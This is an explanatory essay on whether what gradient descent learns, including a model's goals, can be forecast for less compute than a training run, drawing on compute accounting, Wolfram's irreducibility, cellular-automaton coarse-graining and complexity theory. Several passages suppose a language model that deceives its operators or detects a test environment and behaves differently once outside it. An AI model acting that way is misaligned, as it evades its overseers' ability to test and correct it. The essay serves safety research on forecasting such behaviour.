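# Can what gradient descent learns be predicted more cheaply than by running the training?

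## What forecasting a training run means and what training costs

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer program adjusts the weights a little at a time over a large body of examples. Training the biggest language models takes months on thousands of specialised chips and costs millions of dollars. Engineers write the program and choose the examples, but they don't specify what the finished network will do, and mostly find out by trying it.

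Some writers think that nothing worth knowing about the result of a training run can be predicted for much less than the run itself costs. Others accept this for the fine details but expect that the broad outline can be forecast cheaply. Whether such forecasts are possible matters to AI safety because training produces a network's goals, if it has any, as well as its skills. Much of the disagreement depends on what one wants to forecast and how one counts the cost.

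### Training as a repeated step

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components. The architecture is the fixed layout of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear operations that turns an input into an output. The data are the examples. The task supplies a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs are poor. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens (words and fragments of words), and the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the token that comes next.

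The fourth component is the learning rule, usually some form of gradient descent. For each weight, the program works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η × g(W(t))

Here W(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, g for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, because using all the data every time would be wasteful. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Large language models mostly use refinements of SGD, such as the optimiser Adam, which also keep running averages of past gradients but still make repeated small updates.

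Write F1 for the update made with the first batch, F2 for the update with the second, and so on. The final weights after T steps are then

W(T) = FT( … F2( F1( W(0) ) ) … )

A training run is one complete execution of this chain from given starting weights, data, data order and settings. The starting weights and data order are usually chosen at random, and a single number, the seed, fixes those choices. In principle, these inputs fully determine the outcome, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

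Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, compares this chain with the repeated application of z² + c, the formula behind the Mandelbrot set. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) extends the comparison to decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For both the formula and training, one can know the rule completely and still have no quick way to find the result of applying it many times. Simon and colleagues make a related but more hopeful point, that researchers can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of training rather than any hidden part of it.

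### The learned function and the learned goal

Wolfram explains in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that a network's weights determine what it computes. But many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. It therefore helps to distinguish the weights from the learned function, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the trained network computes.

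A learned goal is an objective that the trained network's behaviour is directed towards, which may differ from the one it was trained on. Suppose a network steers a cart through simulated warehouses, training rewards it for reaching the loading door, and the door is yellow in every training warehouse. The network could learn to head for loading doors or for yellow things. Either would score perfectly in training, but in a warehouse with a grey door and a yellow forklift, the first would lead the cart to the door and the second to the forklift.

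Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, put the general case: two networks can perform equally well on the training data, compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. They conclude that standard testing cannot by itself give assurance of safety for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. For forecasting, the lesson is that a correct prediction of the training score may leave the learned goal entirely open. (It is also possible that a network has no goal in any useful sense, in which case a forecast should say so.)

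### Five things one might forecast

A forecast here is a statement about the result of a training run, made before the run or the relevant stage of it, using a method whose compute can be counted. A forecast can be about any of the following, listed from most to least detailed.

1. The exact weights. For a large model this means tens of billions of numbers.
2. The exact learned function, meaning the output for every possible input. This leaves open which of the many equivalent sets of weights produces it.
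3. A particular behaviour or goal, such as whether the cart will follow yellow objects, or whether a language model will deceive its operators under some condition.
4. The probability of each outcome over seeds. Such a forecast might give a 30% chance that a run of this design yields the yellow-seeking cart, without telling which seeds do.
5. An average, such as the final loss over millions of tokens of fresh text.

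The order is by level of detail, and a more detailed forecast is not always more useful. Someone who had the exact weights in advance would still have to run or inspect the network to learn its goals, and would know nothing about how a different seed would have turned out. The final loss, the least detailed forecast, is a single number that helps greatly in planning a budget but could be identical for the two carts.

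Simon and colleagues want their proposed theory to predict aggregate statistics and the average case accurately, which puts it at the coarse end of this list. They compare a theory of everything in the network to a map as large as the territory. They leave a model's goals and personality to a separate level of study, which they call psychology, and describe their own "mechanics" of learning as the level farthest from it. So even strong optimists about theory may not be promising item 3.

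### What a run costs

Nearly all the work in training a language model is multiplication and addition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the count in its appendix. When a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two floating-point operations (FLOP). Working back through the network to obtain the gradient takes about twice as many again, so the total is six. With "parameters" as the usual word for weights in this setting, the rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made standard is

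training cost in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss language model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, and estimates that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The main run used around 6 million GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does this work), and the paper estimates that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Meta (2024) reports 7.0 million GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU hour, the Apertus run would cost about 12 million dollars and the Llama run about 14 million.

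The rule is approximate. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts the operations of the Llama 2 models in more detail and gets totals 12% to 20% higher. The rule also assumes that every parameter is used for every token, so for models that use only some of them, one counts only the active parameters. Some of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers depend on training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula for large dense language models in their annex and accept estimates within 30%. Errors of that size hardly matter here, because the methods in dispute differ from a full run in compute by a factor of a thousand or more.

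| Operation | FLOP | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| Touching each training token once, at one operation per token | 1.5 × 10¹³ | about 1 in 420 billion |
| A pilot run at one thousandth of the cost | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Passing all the data once through the finished network, without training | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 3 |
| The full training run | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |

The first row gives the minimum compute for any forecast that uses all the training data. A method that skips some tokens could use less, but it may skip the ones that matter. The full run takes more than 100 billion times as much compute as this minimum. A gap that large doesn't rule out a forecast that uses far less compute than training, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

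Pilot runs are the low-compute forecasting method that developers actually use. A thousandth of the compute budget would train a model of about 2.2 billion parameters on some 470 billion tokens, and at the same efficiency the 4,096 GPUs would finish in a little over two hours. Meta ran pilots of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP for its Llama 3 models before committing 3.8 × 10²⁵ to the largest, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The European Commission excludes such exploratory runs from a model's training compute if they contribute only through what people learn from them. A comparison of forecasting with training should count their compute as part of the forecast.

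In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the network produces its own attempts at a task and training strengthens the successful ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for generating the attempts, scoring them with a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. By the rule above, this comes to about ten FLOP per parameter per generated token instead of six. The bigger problem for a forecaster is that the data don't exist beforehand. Each batch depends on the weights at that moment, so only the tasks and the rule for scoring them are available in advance.

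### Operations, steps and elapsed time

People who claim that a forecast must cost about as much as training may have any of three quantities in mind.

The usual measure of training compute is the total number of operations, which the 6 × parameters × tokens rule estimates. This total largely determines how much the chips and electricity cost.

A second quantity is the number of steps that must run in sequence. Thousands of GPUs can share the work within a step, but step 501 cannot begin until step 500 has updated the weights. With batches of 16 million tokens, the example run has about 940,000 steps. Meta scheduled 1.2 million steps for the largest Llama 3 model, with batches that grew from 4 million to 16 million tokens.

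Elapsed time depends on the number of operations, the number of steps, and the hardware. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the batch size unchanged, the speed of each GPU fell only from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second. The cluster therefore ran about 1.9 times as fast, with no change in the operations or steps needed for a given amount of text. Mishaps and restarts also add time. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists two stages of a 70-billion-parameter run that each covered 0.40 trillion tokens on 512 nodes of the same supercomputer; one took 158 hours and the other 113.

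A forecasting method can save time without saving computation. A thousand different pilot runs, each using a thousandth of the full run's operations, use as many operations in total as the full run, but with enough machines they could all finish within an afternoon. That saves nothing for a laboratory with a fixed budget, but it might be exactly what a safety team needs to get an answer before the launch date.

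### Forecasting a result and checking one

Confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a developer claims that a trained 70-billion-parameter network reaches a certain loss on fresh text. Checking this requires only forward passes, which *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) puts at two FLOP per parameter per token. On a million tokens that comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one part in 45 million of the training compute. If the developer also claims that the weights came from a particular run, and saved checkpoints during it, a checker can rerun a few of the segments between checkpoints. Rerunning a thousandth of the steps takes a thousandth of the run's compute, and will probably expose a wholesale fabrication but may miss a small alteration.

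A claim about every possible input, such as "this model never deceives anyone", can be hard to confirm even with the finished weights. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that deciding whether a feedforward network has any non-trivial alignment property over its full range of inputs is NP-hard. Every known method for solving NP-hard problems becomes impractically slow on the worst cases as the problem grows. The result follows from earlier work on verifying neural networks, and it does not show that the networks people train are among the worst cases.

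Even a check that takes little compute can't replace a low-compute forecast, because the check needs the trained weights, and by the time those exist, all the compute for training has been spent.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The disputed thesis has a strong and a weak form. The strong form says that no method can forecast anything useful about a run's result, including the trained model's goals, with substantially less compute than the run itself. The weak form says only that no method can predict the exact weights or the full learned function with less compute than the run. The strong form implies the weak one, but evidence for the weak form does little to support the strong one.

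Few writers explicitly defend the strong form. *The limited upside of interpretability* comes near it on a related question. It appeals to computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose result cannot be found substantially faster than by carrying out its steps, and concludes that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behaviour in an environment is to run it there. It still allows for coarse predictions of limited scope. A commenter gave the example of AlphaZero, the game-playing program. Nobody can foresee its chess moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can foresee that it will win. This exchange concerns how a finished system will act, whereas a forecast of training concerns which system training will produce, and either kind of prediction might be feasible without the other.

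There is already evidence against the strong claim, taken literally. Meta forecast the largest Llama 3.1 model's score on a test of school science questions from small runs and older models, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Meta also warns users that the model's potential outputs "cannot be predicted in advance", but this is consistent with the forecast because an average score can be predictable even when individual outputs are not. A defender of the strong claim can reply that test scores and losses (which developers extrapolate with fitted formulas, or scaling laws) are not the useful things to predict, and that the claim was always about behaviour and goals. The real disagreement is over items 3 and 4 on the list above.

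Whether the weak or the strong claim holds for an AI's goals matters a great deal to people who want to know those goals before the AI exists. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* argues that giving an AI system the right values requires predicting some aspects of its behaviour, and that such predictions may be impossible for sufficiently intelligent systems. If only the weak claim is true, a developer might spend a thousandth of the budget to learn that a planned run is likely to produce a deceptive model, and change the data before starting. If the strong claim is true, the developer can only find out by doing the run or something equally expensive. Doing the run creates the possibly dangerous model, and the developer then has to rely on inspecting and containing a system whose goals nobody knew beforehand.

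## The argument from computational irreducibility

People who doubt that training can be forecast with less computation than a full run often appeal to computational irreducibility. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram developed this idea in the 1980s from experiments on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update together, step after step, by one fixed rule.

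### Two rules for a row of cells

In the simplest ("elementary") cellular automata, the cells form a single row and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbers each rule by reading its eight outcomes as a binary number.

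| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 has a formula that gives its state after any number of steps without running them. A cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t nearest cells on each side were all black at the start. An isolated block of 1,000 black cells therefore has 1,000 − 2t cells left after t steps, until it disappears at step 500.

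Rule 30 looks no more complicated in the table. Starting from a single black cell, it gives 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001 in the next four rows, and most of the pattern soon looks random. Nobody knows a formula for the colour of the centre cell at step t. The straightforward method is to compute every row in turn, which takes about a trillion cell updates for the first million rows.

Rule 30 may be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to get its result much faster than by running it step by step. The lack of a known formula doesn't prove this, since someone may still find a shortcut.

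Wolfram expects irreducibility in general because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. He argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that a person or an AI predicting such a process is also performing a computation, which is at best as sophisticated as the process itself, so the predictor can't systematically reach the outcome in fewer steps. The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, equal sophistication doesn't obviously mean that prediction takes as much computation as the process does. For example, two programs can both sort a list while one takes a thousand times as long as the other.

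Wolfram also tried to predict an automaton's behavior with a neural network of about 800,000 weights. He trained it on 32 million examples to predict the lower half of a pattern 64 cells wide from the upper half. The network predicted the simple parts well and the complicated parts only vaguely. This is some evidence that shortcuts are hard to learn, although a different method might have found one.

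### Wolfram's minimal models of learning

Wolfram applied the idea to machine learning in an August 2024 essay. He began with an ordinary network of about 100 weights, trained to reproduce a simple function with a few jumps, and then looked for the simplest systems that could still learn. One was a "rule array", a grid in which each cell at each step follows either rule 4 or rule 146. To train it, he switched one randomly chosen entry at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This procedure easily found an array in which a pattern starting from a single black cell dies out after exactly 50 steps. An array built from the logical operations AND and XOR came close to reproducing the original function after 50,000 such changes. A stripped-down transformer, trained the same way, learned to continue a sine wave.

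Different sequences of mutations led to different solutions, and most looked irregular, with no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. He could build a simple solution to the 50-step problem by hand, by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but mutation usually didn't produce it. He concludes that training samples from the complicated behaviour that simple programs produce anyway and keeps whatever happens to fit the target, rather than constructing explainable mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from stones that were lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is which stones were available.

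The experiments support a narrower conclusion. Wolfram judged the solutions largely by looking at them, and he expects, but does not prove, that the computations inside them are irreducible. He also did most of the training by random mutation, which is unlike gradient descent. He also tried a method closer to gradient descent, making the single most helpful change at every step. For a lifetime target and a uniform starting array, this method found a slow but very mechanical solution. On the function, it usually got stuck. How irregular a solution looks may therefore depend on the learning method as well as on the task.

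One of Wolfram's checks is more relevant to learned goals because it concerns inputs that were absent from training. He took an array that had learned the function and tried every possible input. The most common outcome was a blank row, and the next two were the values that the function takes in the training examples. He found no simple description of which inputs led to which outcome, and a small change to an input could switch the outcome. The frequencies did have a clear pattern, but he obtained them by enumeration, which leaves open whether anyone could have forecast them.

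Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that we can predict with limited effort. He counts the smooth training curves of large networks as a likely example, but doubts whether we will learn much from such regularities about the information processing that people care about.

### From ecosystems to AI systems

Peter Park applied the idea of computational irreducibility to AI safety in *The limited upside of interpretability*. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's weights and internal signals to work out what it is computing. Park doubts that this will let them predict what an advanced AI will do.

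Park suggests that large networks resemble living systems more than engineered ones, and he quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares the intricate products of gradient descent with those of evolution. Park also cites an ecology paper by Beckage and colleagues, which gives three reasons why ecosystems are irreducible: nobody can list in advance which features of a niche will matter, ecological communities are complex, and these communities can create states that never existed before. Park thinks all three are likely to hold for an advanced AI and its surroundings too. If they do, data about the AI's internals would not let anyone predict its behavior faster than by running it.

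Park gives Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology as an example of the narrow predictions that coarse models still allow. The principle correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but it predicts almost nothing else about the animals.

The argument depends on an analogy that suits reinforcement learning better than training on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, the network's own attempts become its training data, much as an organism alters its niche.

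### The replies to Park

Several readers objected in the comments. One of them, Erik, agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it. But he pointed out that interpretability researchers are looking for facts that can be extracted with little work and that support important coarse predictions, and irreducibility doesn't rule these out. For example, researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether the AI is still in a test environment, change its output, and see the AI start to behave differently. Erik called this example unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

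Beren made a similar point about questions such as "is this model deceptive", and added that networks are much easier to study than brains because researchers know the learning algorithm and the training data exactly, can read every weight, and can repeat experiments on identical copies. Park had cited the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain, as a warning. Esben replied that the project might have failed as much because of management and strategy as because of irreducibility.

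Another commenter objected to the concept of computational irreducibility because it turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. The commenter wrote that all sciences outside fundamental physics use coarse models, which predict new situations fairly well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Nobody can say beforehand whether the study of neural networks will resemble chemistry or ecology.

Beth thought the argument proved too much, because humans are also complex, yet we usefully predict them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, and said his point was that intentions are hard to identify from inside a brain. In his answer to Esben, he guessed that deceptive intent is a fine-grained trait in a network's internal data, even if it is coarse in behaviour.

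Given that concession, much of the dispute is about whether a goal is a coarse or a fine property. It may be both. A coin toss has a coarse result, heads or tails, that depends on tiny details of the throw. Similarly, "follows yellow objects" is a short description of a trained network, but whether a network fits it might depend on small accidents of training. Erik's and Beren's replies don't settle this, because they concern finished networks.

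### Predictable summaries of unpredictable automata

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld gave a more general answer in 2004. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that the pessimistic argument assumes a need for infinite precision, whereas physicists usually want only coarse or statistical information. They therefore looked for summaries of cellular automata that follow simpler rules of their own. A longer paper followed in 2006, in which Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, set out the procedure for an automaton with rule A:

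1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which gives each possible block pattern a single coarse colour and discards the rest of the information.
3. Take every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, x₁, x₂ and x₃, run rule A on it for N steps, and record the resulting middle block.
4. Check whether the coarse colour of that block depends only on the coarse colours of the three starting blocks. If it does, the dependence defines a new rule B.

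In symbols, the condition is

P(Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

If the condition fails, one tries another P or another N. If it holds, one can summarise the starting row and run B instead of A, with N times fewer cells and N times fewer steps. The forecast is exact, but it covers only the coarse colours.

Rule 146 shows how much computation this can save. It produces seemingly random patterns, but when its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block is coloured black only if all three cells are black, it reduces to rule 128, which has a formula. This works because, as the table above shows, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row under rule 146. Runs of three or more black cells therefore lose a cell at each end at every step, and new ones never form.

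Such a summary can also lose the behavior of interest, as it does in this example. From a random start, a given block of three cells is solid black after nine steps only if 21 particular cells were all black at the beginning, which has a chance of about one in two million. The summary therefore soon turns almost entirely white while rule 146 goes on producing irregular patterns, so it is of little use to anyone interested in those patterns.

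Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of detail that coarse-graining discards. Some differences between starting rows are irrelevant, because their effects on the automaton die out. Others are relevant, because their effects may spread without limit, even though they never change the coarse colours. Reducing rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant detail, which is how a complicated rule can have such a simple summary.

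They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 they failed on were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from these by swapping left with right or black with white. They suspected that with more computing power they could coarse-grain these too.

The figure of 240 includes some very weak successes. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of only one elementary rule proven irreducible, rule 110, which can carry out any computation a computer can. Its simplest summary marks every block showing 01010 as black and all others as white. Rule 110 never generates that pattern, so the summary is white from the first coarse step onwards. This forecast about an irreducible process is correct but of little use. *Prediction* (2010) describes coarse-grained rule 110 as relatively simple and predictable, which overstates the result.

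A better example is Albert and Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can also perform any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the parts of its rule that the design left open, then found a four-colour summary that never changes and records three kinds of persistent structure. Researchers have since studied which summaries are informative. *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, by Weeks, Polack and Stepney, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one pattern reveals about another, to relate coarse-grainings to the structures they pick out.

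Finding a summary can also take a lot of computation. Two coarse colours can be assigned to blocks of four cells in about 65,000 ways, and to blocks of seven in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven on a laptop by abandoning unpromising choices early. They found 56 new reductions between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells, and left open how to prove that none remain. Once found, though, a summary works for every starting row.

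### What this leaves open for training

Nobody has proved that ordinary training is irreducible. Complexity theorists have proved that certain training problems are hard in the worst case, but those results needn't hold for the networks that developers train. Wolfram's essay gives reasons to suspect that training is irreducible, and Park's argument applies to training only by analogy with ecosystems.

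A proof of irreducibility might also leave room for useful savings. Israeli and Goldenfeld note that the definition of irreducibility is loose, because it is often unclear how to compare running times on different machines. They fall back on the claim that no finite computation can predict an irreducible system's behavior in the limit of infinite time. A training run stops after a set number of steps, and the practical question is whether someone can learn the result for a thousandth of the cost. Irreducibility in the infinite-time sense doesn't exclude a saving of that size. Even rule 110 allows some savings. After the first 21 steps, so many patterns have become impossible that a table for updating blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3% of its entries. Wolfram calls limited savings of this sort "superficial reducibility", but they might matter to a developer facing a bill of 12 million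 dollars.

The work on coarse-graining shows that an irreducible process can have predictable summaries, but not that learned goals are among them. Israeli and Goldenfeld think such summaries are common in automata because the one small rule that governs every cell at every step contains too little information to produce complicated behaviour at large scales. They support this with numerical experiments but haven't proved it. A training program is also short, but it takes in new data at every step, eventually trillions of tokens, so their explanation may not apply to training.

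Their condition suggests a test for any proposed summary of training. If two runs have the same summary at one stage and continue in the same way, they should have at least approximately the same summary later. The two warehouse carts show that training loss alone fails this test as a guide to goals, so a forecast of goals would also need other information, such as a feature of the data or a measurement on a pilot run.

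An argument that learned goals are unpredictable would have to show that no information we can get with far less compute than the full training run predicts them much better than guessing. It wouldn't be enough to show that goals vary between seeds, because small runs might still reveal the probability of each outcome. Goals could also be hard to predict even if they didn't vary between seeds. Every full-sized run might develop the same goal while no smaller run showed any trace of it, so we would discover the goal only after a full run.

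## What complexity theory proves about predicting gradient descent

Wolfram's principle is a conjecture, but complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory problems require, has a proven theorem in the same spirit. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. For any reasonable time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) × log f(n) steps but not in substantially fewer than f(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² steps but not in n.

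The proof supposes that a program K can take any program M and any input, and work out in far fewer than f steps whether M would answer yes within f steps. One could then write a program N that takes the text of a program M, uses K to predict whether M would answer yes within f steps when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. N is almost as fast as K. When N is given its own text, it answers no if K predicts a yes, and it answers yes, well within the limit, if K predicts that N will not answer yes in time. K is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

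The theorem covers a whole class of programs and inputs. Any single case has a trivial shortcut, a program that just prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program that is. A forecaster could also be right about nearly all the programs people actually write without contradicting the theorem. To apply this reasoning to neural networks, one first has to show that training can carry out hard computations.

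### Training examples that act as logic gates

Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2019) did this for a very simple learner in *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*. Online gradient descent updates the weights after each example. Their version repeatedly goes through a fixed list of examples in the same order, as some people do when they run SGD in practice.

The learner is a support vector machine, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results (written w·x), and classifies the input by the sign of the total. In the basic construction, every example has the label +1 and the learning rate is 1. Training then follows one rule:

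if w·x < 1, replace w by w + x; if w·x > 1, leave w unchanged

The proof depends on the "if" in this rule. A weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false, and 0 for a bit that has no value yet. Chatziafratis and colleagues designed short sequences of examples that act on these bits. One sequence resets a bit to 0, one copies a bit into an empty weight, and one computes NAND, which is false if both inputs are true and true otherwise. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical circuit.

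The NAND gate uses three weights, the first two for the inputs and the third for the result. Training on the example (0, 0, −1) lowers the third weight to −1. The next example is (−2, −2, −2), for which w·x is −2 times the sum of the weights. If both inputs are true, the weights are (1, 1, −1), so w·x = −2. Because this is below 1, the rule adds the example to the weights, giving (−1, −1, −3). If only one input is true, w·x = 2, and if neither is, w·x = 6, so the weights don't change. The remaining examples clear the inputs and add 2 to the third weight.

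| Inputs | Start | After (0, 0, −1) | After (−2, −2, −2) | After resetting both inputs | After (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| false, true | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| true, false | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| true, true | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, −3) | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −1) |

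Resetting an input takes two examples. The first, with −2 in that position, turns a weight of +1 into −1 and leaves a weight of −1 unchanged. The second, with +1, raises the weight from −1 to 0. Because this gate destroys its inputs, the construction copies them first. Copying each of the two inputs takes five examples and the gate itself takes seven, so a complete NAND gate takes 17.

The full list of examples has five parts. The first sets the circuit's input bits to false if they have no value yet. The second evaluates the gates one after another. The third checks whether the output equals a chosen target and, if so, makes the first weight positive. The fourth copies the output back into the input, and the fifth clears the gates. Each pass through the data therefore applies the circuit once, using the previous pass's output as its input after the first pass.

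This repetition makes the run hard to predict. A circuit that maps n bits to n bits can describe one step of a computer with n bits of memory, and applying it repeatedly runs the computer. Deciding whether the target ever appears is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and that every other problem in the class can be quickly translated into it. Another PSPACE-complete problem is deciding which player has a winning strategy in a version of chess generalised to boards of any size. Since the first weight becomes positive exactly when the target appears, deciding whether it ever does is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Unless all PSPACE problems can be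 solved in polynomial time, which almost no specialist believes, no method can decide this in polynomial time for every list of examples.

### How far the construction reaches

The proof assumes an adversary who chooses both the data and their order, and unlimited passes over the data. Other conditions are easier to relax. Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the construction to any fixed learning rate by rescaling the data, and to a moderate amount of regularisation, a penalty that shrinks the weights at every step. They also adapt it to networks trained on squared error with one hidden layer, which needs only a single ReLU unit. (A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.)

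The method apparently fails for ordinary least squares, where the model is a weighted sum and the loss is the squared error. Each update is then a linear function of the weights plus a constant, and any sequence of such updates has the same form. NAND doesn't have this form, so no sequence of these updates can compute it.

The same fact gives a shortcut. One can write each update as a matrix and multiply the matrices for one pass into a single matrix. Squaring that matrix repeatedly gives the effect of 2, 4, 8 and more passes. For 1,000 examples and a trillion passes, this takes about 1,080 matrix multiplications instead of 10¹⁵ updates, though each multiplication takes more computation than an update, and one has to round the entries to stop them from growing unmanageably long. So at least one common form of gradient descent is reducible in Wolfram's sense.

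Even in the hard cases, some things about the run are easy to predict. For the support vector machine with regularisation, Chatziafratis and colleagues note that the weights come close to a single point, the best weights for the data set as a whole. "Viewed from afar", they write, the process is nearly converging, while up close "it exhibits astonishing complexity". Because the loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global minimum, one can compute that point efficiently without following the run. That point gives the approximate final loss and the classification of any input that isn't close to the boundary between the two classes.

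This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's automata, in which a complicated process has a simple summary. But the unpredictable part here is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which depends on fine details. We would need empirical evidence to tell whether a learned goal is more like the point the weights approach or like the sign of the first weight, since this proof doesn't establish that.

### Very long runs and ordinary runs

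An n-bit circuit can pass through up to 2ⁿ different states before it repeats itself, so the number of passes can be enormous even when the data set is small. For example, a circuit could treat 100 bits as a binary number and add one each time, with "all bits true" as the target. This takes about 700 NAND gates, including the check for the target, and based on the sizes of the gadgets, the data set would have roughly 15,000 examples. The first weight becomes positive after about 1.3 × 10³⁰ passes, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion passes per second.

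Anyone who recognised the counter could give the answer at once, so even a very long run can be predictable. The theorem is about methods that must work for every circuit, including those in which nobody can find a pattern.

PSPACE-hardness concerns only training runs that are exponentially longer than their own description. Ordinary runs are much shorter. The 70-billion-parameter run described earlier, for example, has about 940,000 steps. One can always predict a run by carrying out its steps, and this takes polynomial time if the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the data and the network, and each step takes polynomial time.

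The condition on each step may not hold when the computer must handle every digit exactly. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that in deep networks with polynomial activations such as x², the numbers can become so long that finding even the sign of one entry of the gradient is probably infeasible in the worst case. With ReLU, or with any activation that the computer rounds to a fixed number of bits, computing the gradient takes polynomial time. Real hardware rounds everything, so computing the gradient in ordinary training also takes polynomial time.

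"Polynomial time" is also too coarse a measure for the question developers care about. A full training run and a forecast that uses a thousandth of its compute both take polynomial time. The hardness result for online gradient descent therefore can't settle whether forecasting an ordinary run takes as much compute as the run itself.

The time hierarchy theorem does make finer distinctions. To apply it here, someone would have to build training runs that carry out arbitrary programs with little overhead, so that a fast forecast of the training would also predict the program's result faster than the theorem allows. Researchers have shown in several ways that gradient descent can imitate other computations. For instance, *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) constructs a loss on which gradient descent traces the steps of a Turing machine, though in a space whose dimension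 grows with the machine's number of possible states. Overhead of that size would make the resulting bound useless for a real run. Even without that overhead, a bound would apply only to the worst data that somebody could construct.

### Steps that cannot run in parallel

Complexity theory's results about elapsed time are more relevant. Some long calculations are easy to divide among many workers. For example, a thousand people can add a million numbers by each adding a thousand and then combining the totals in pairs. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the number of successive steps grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size.

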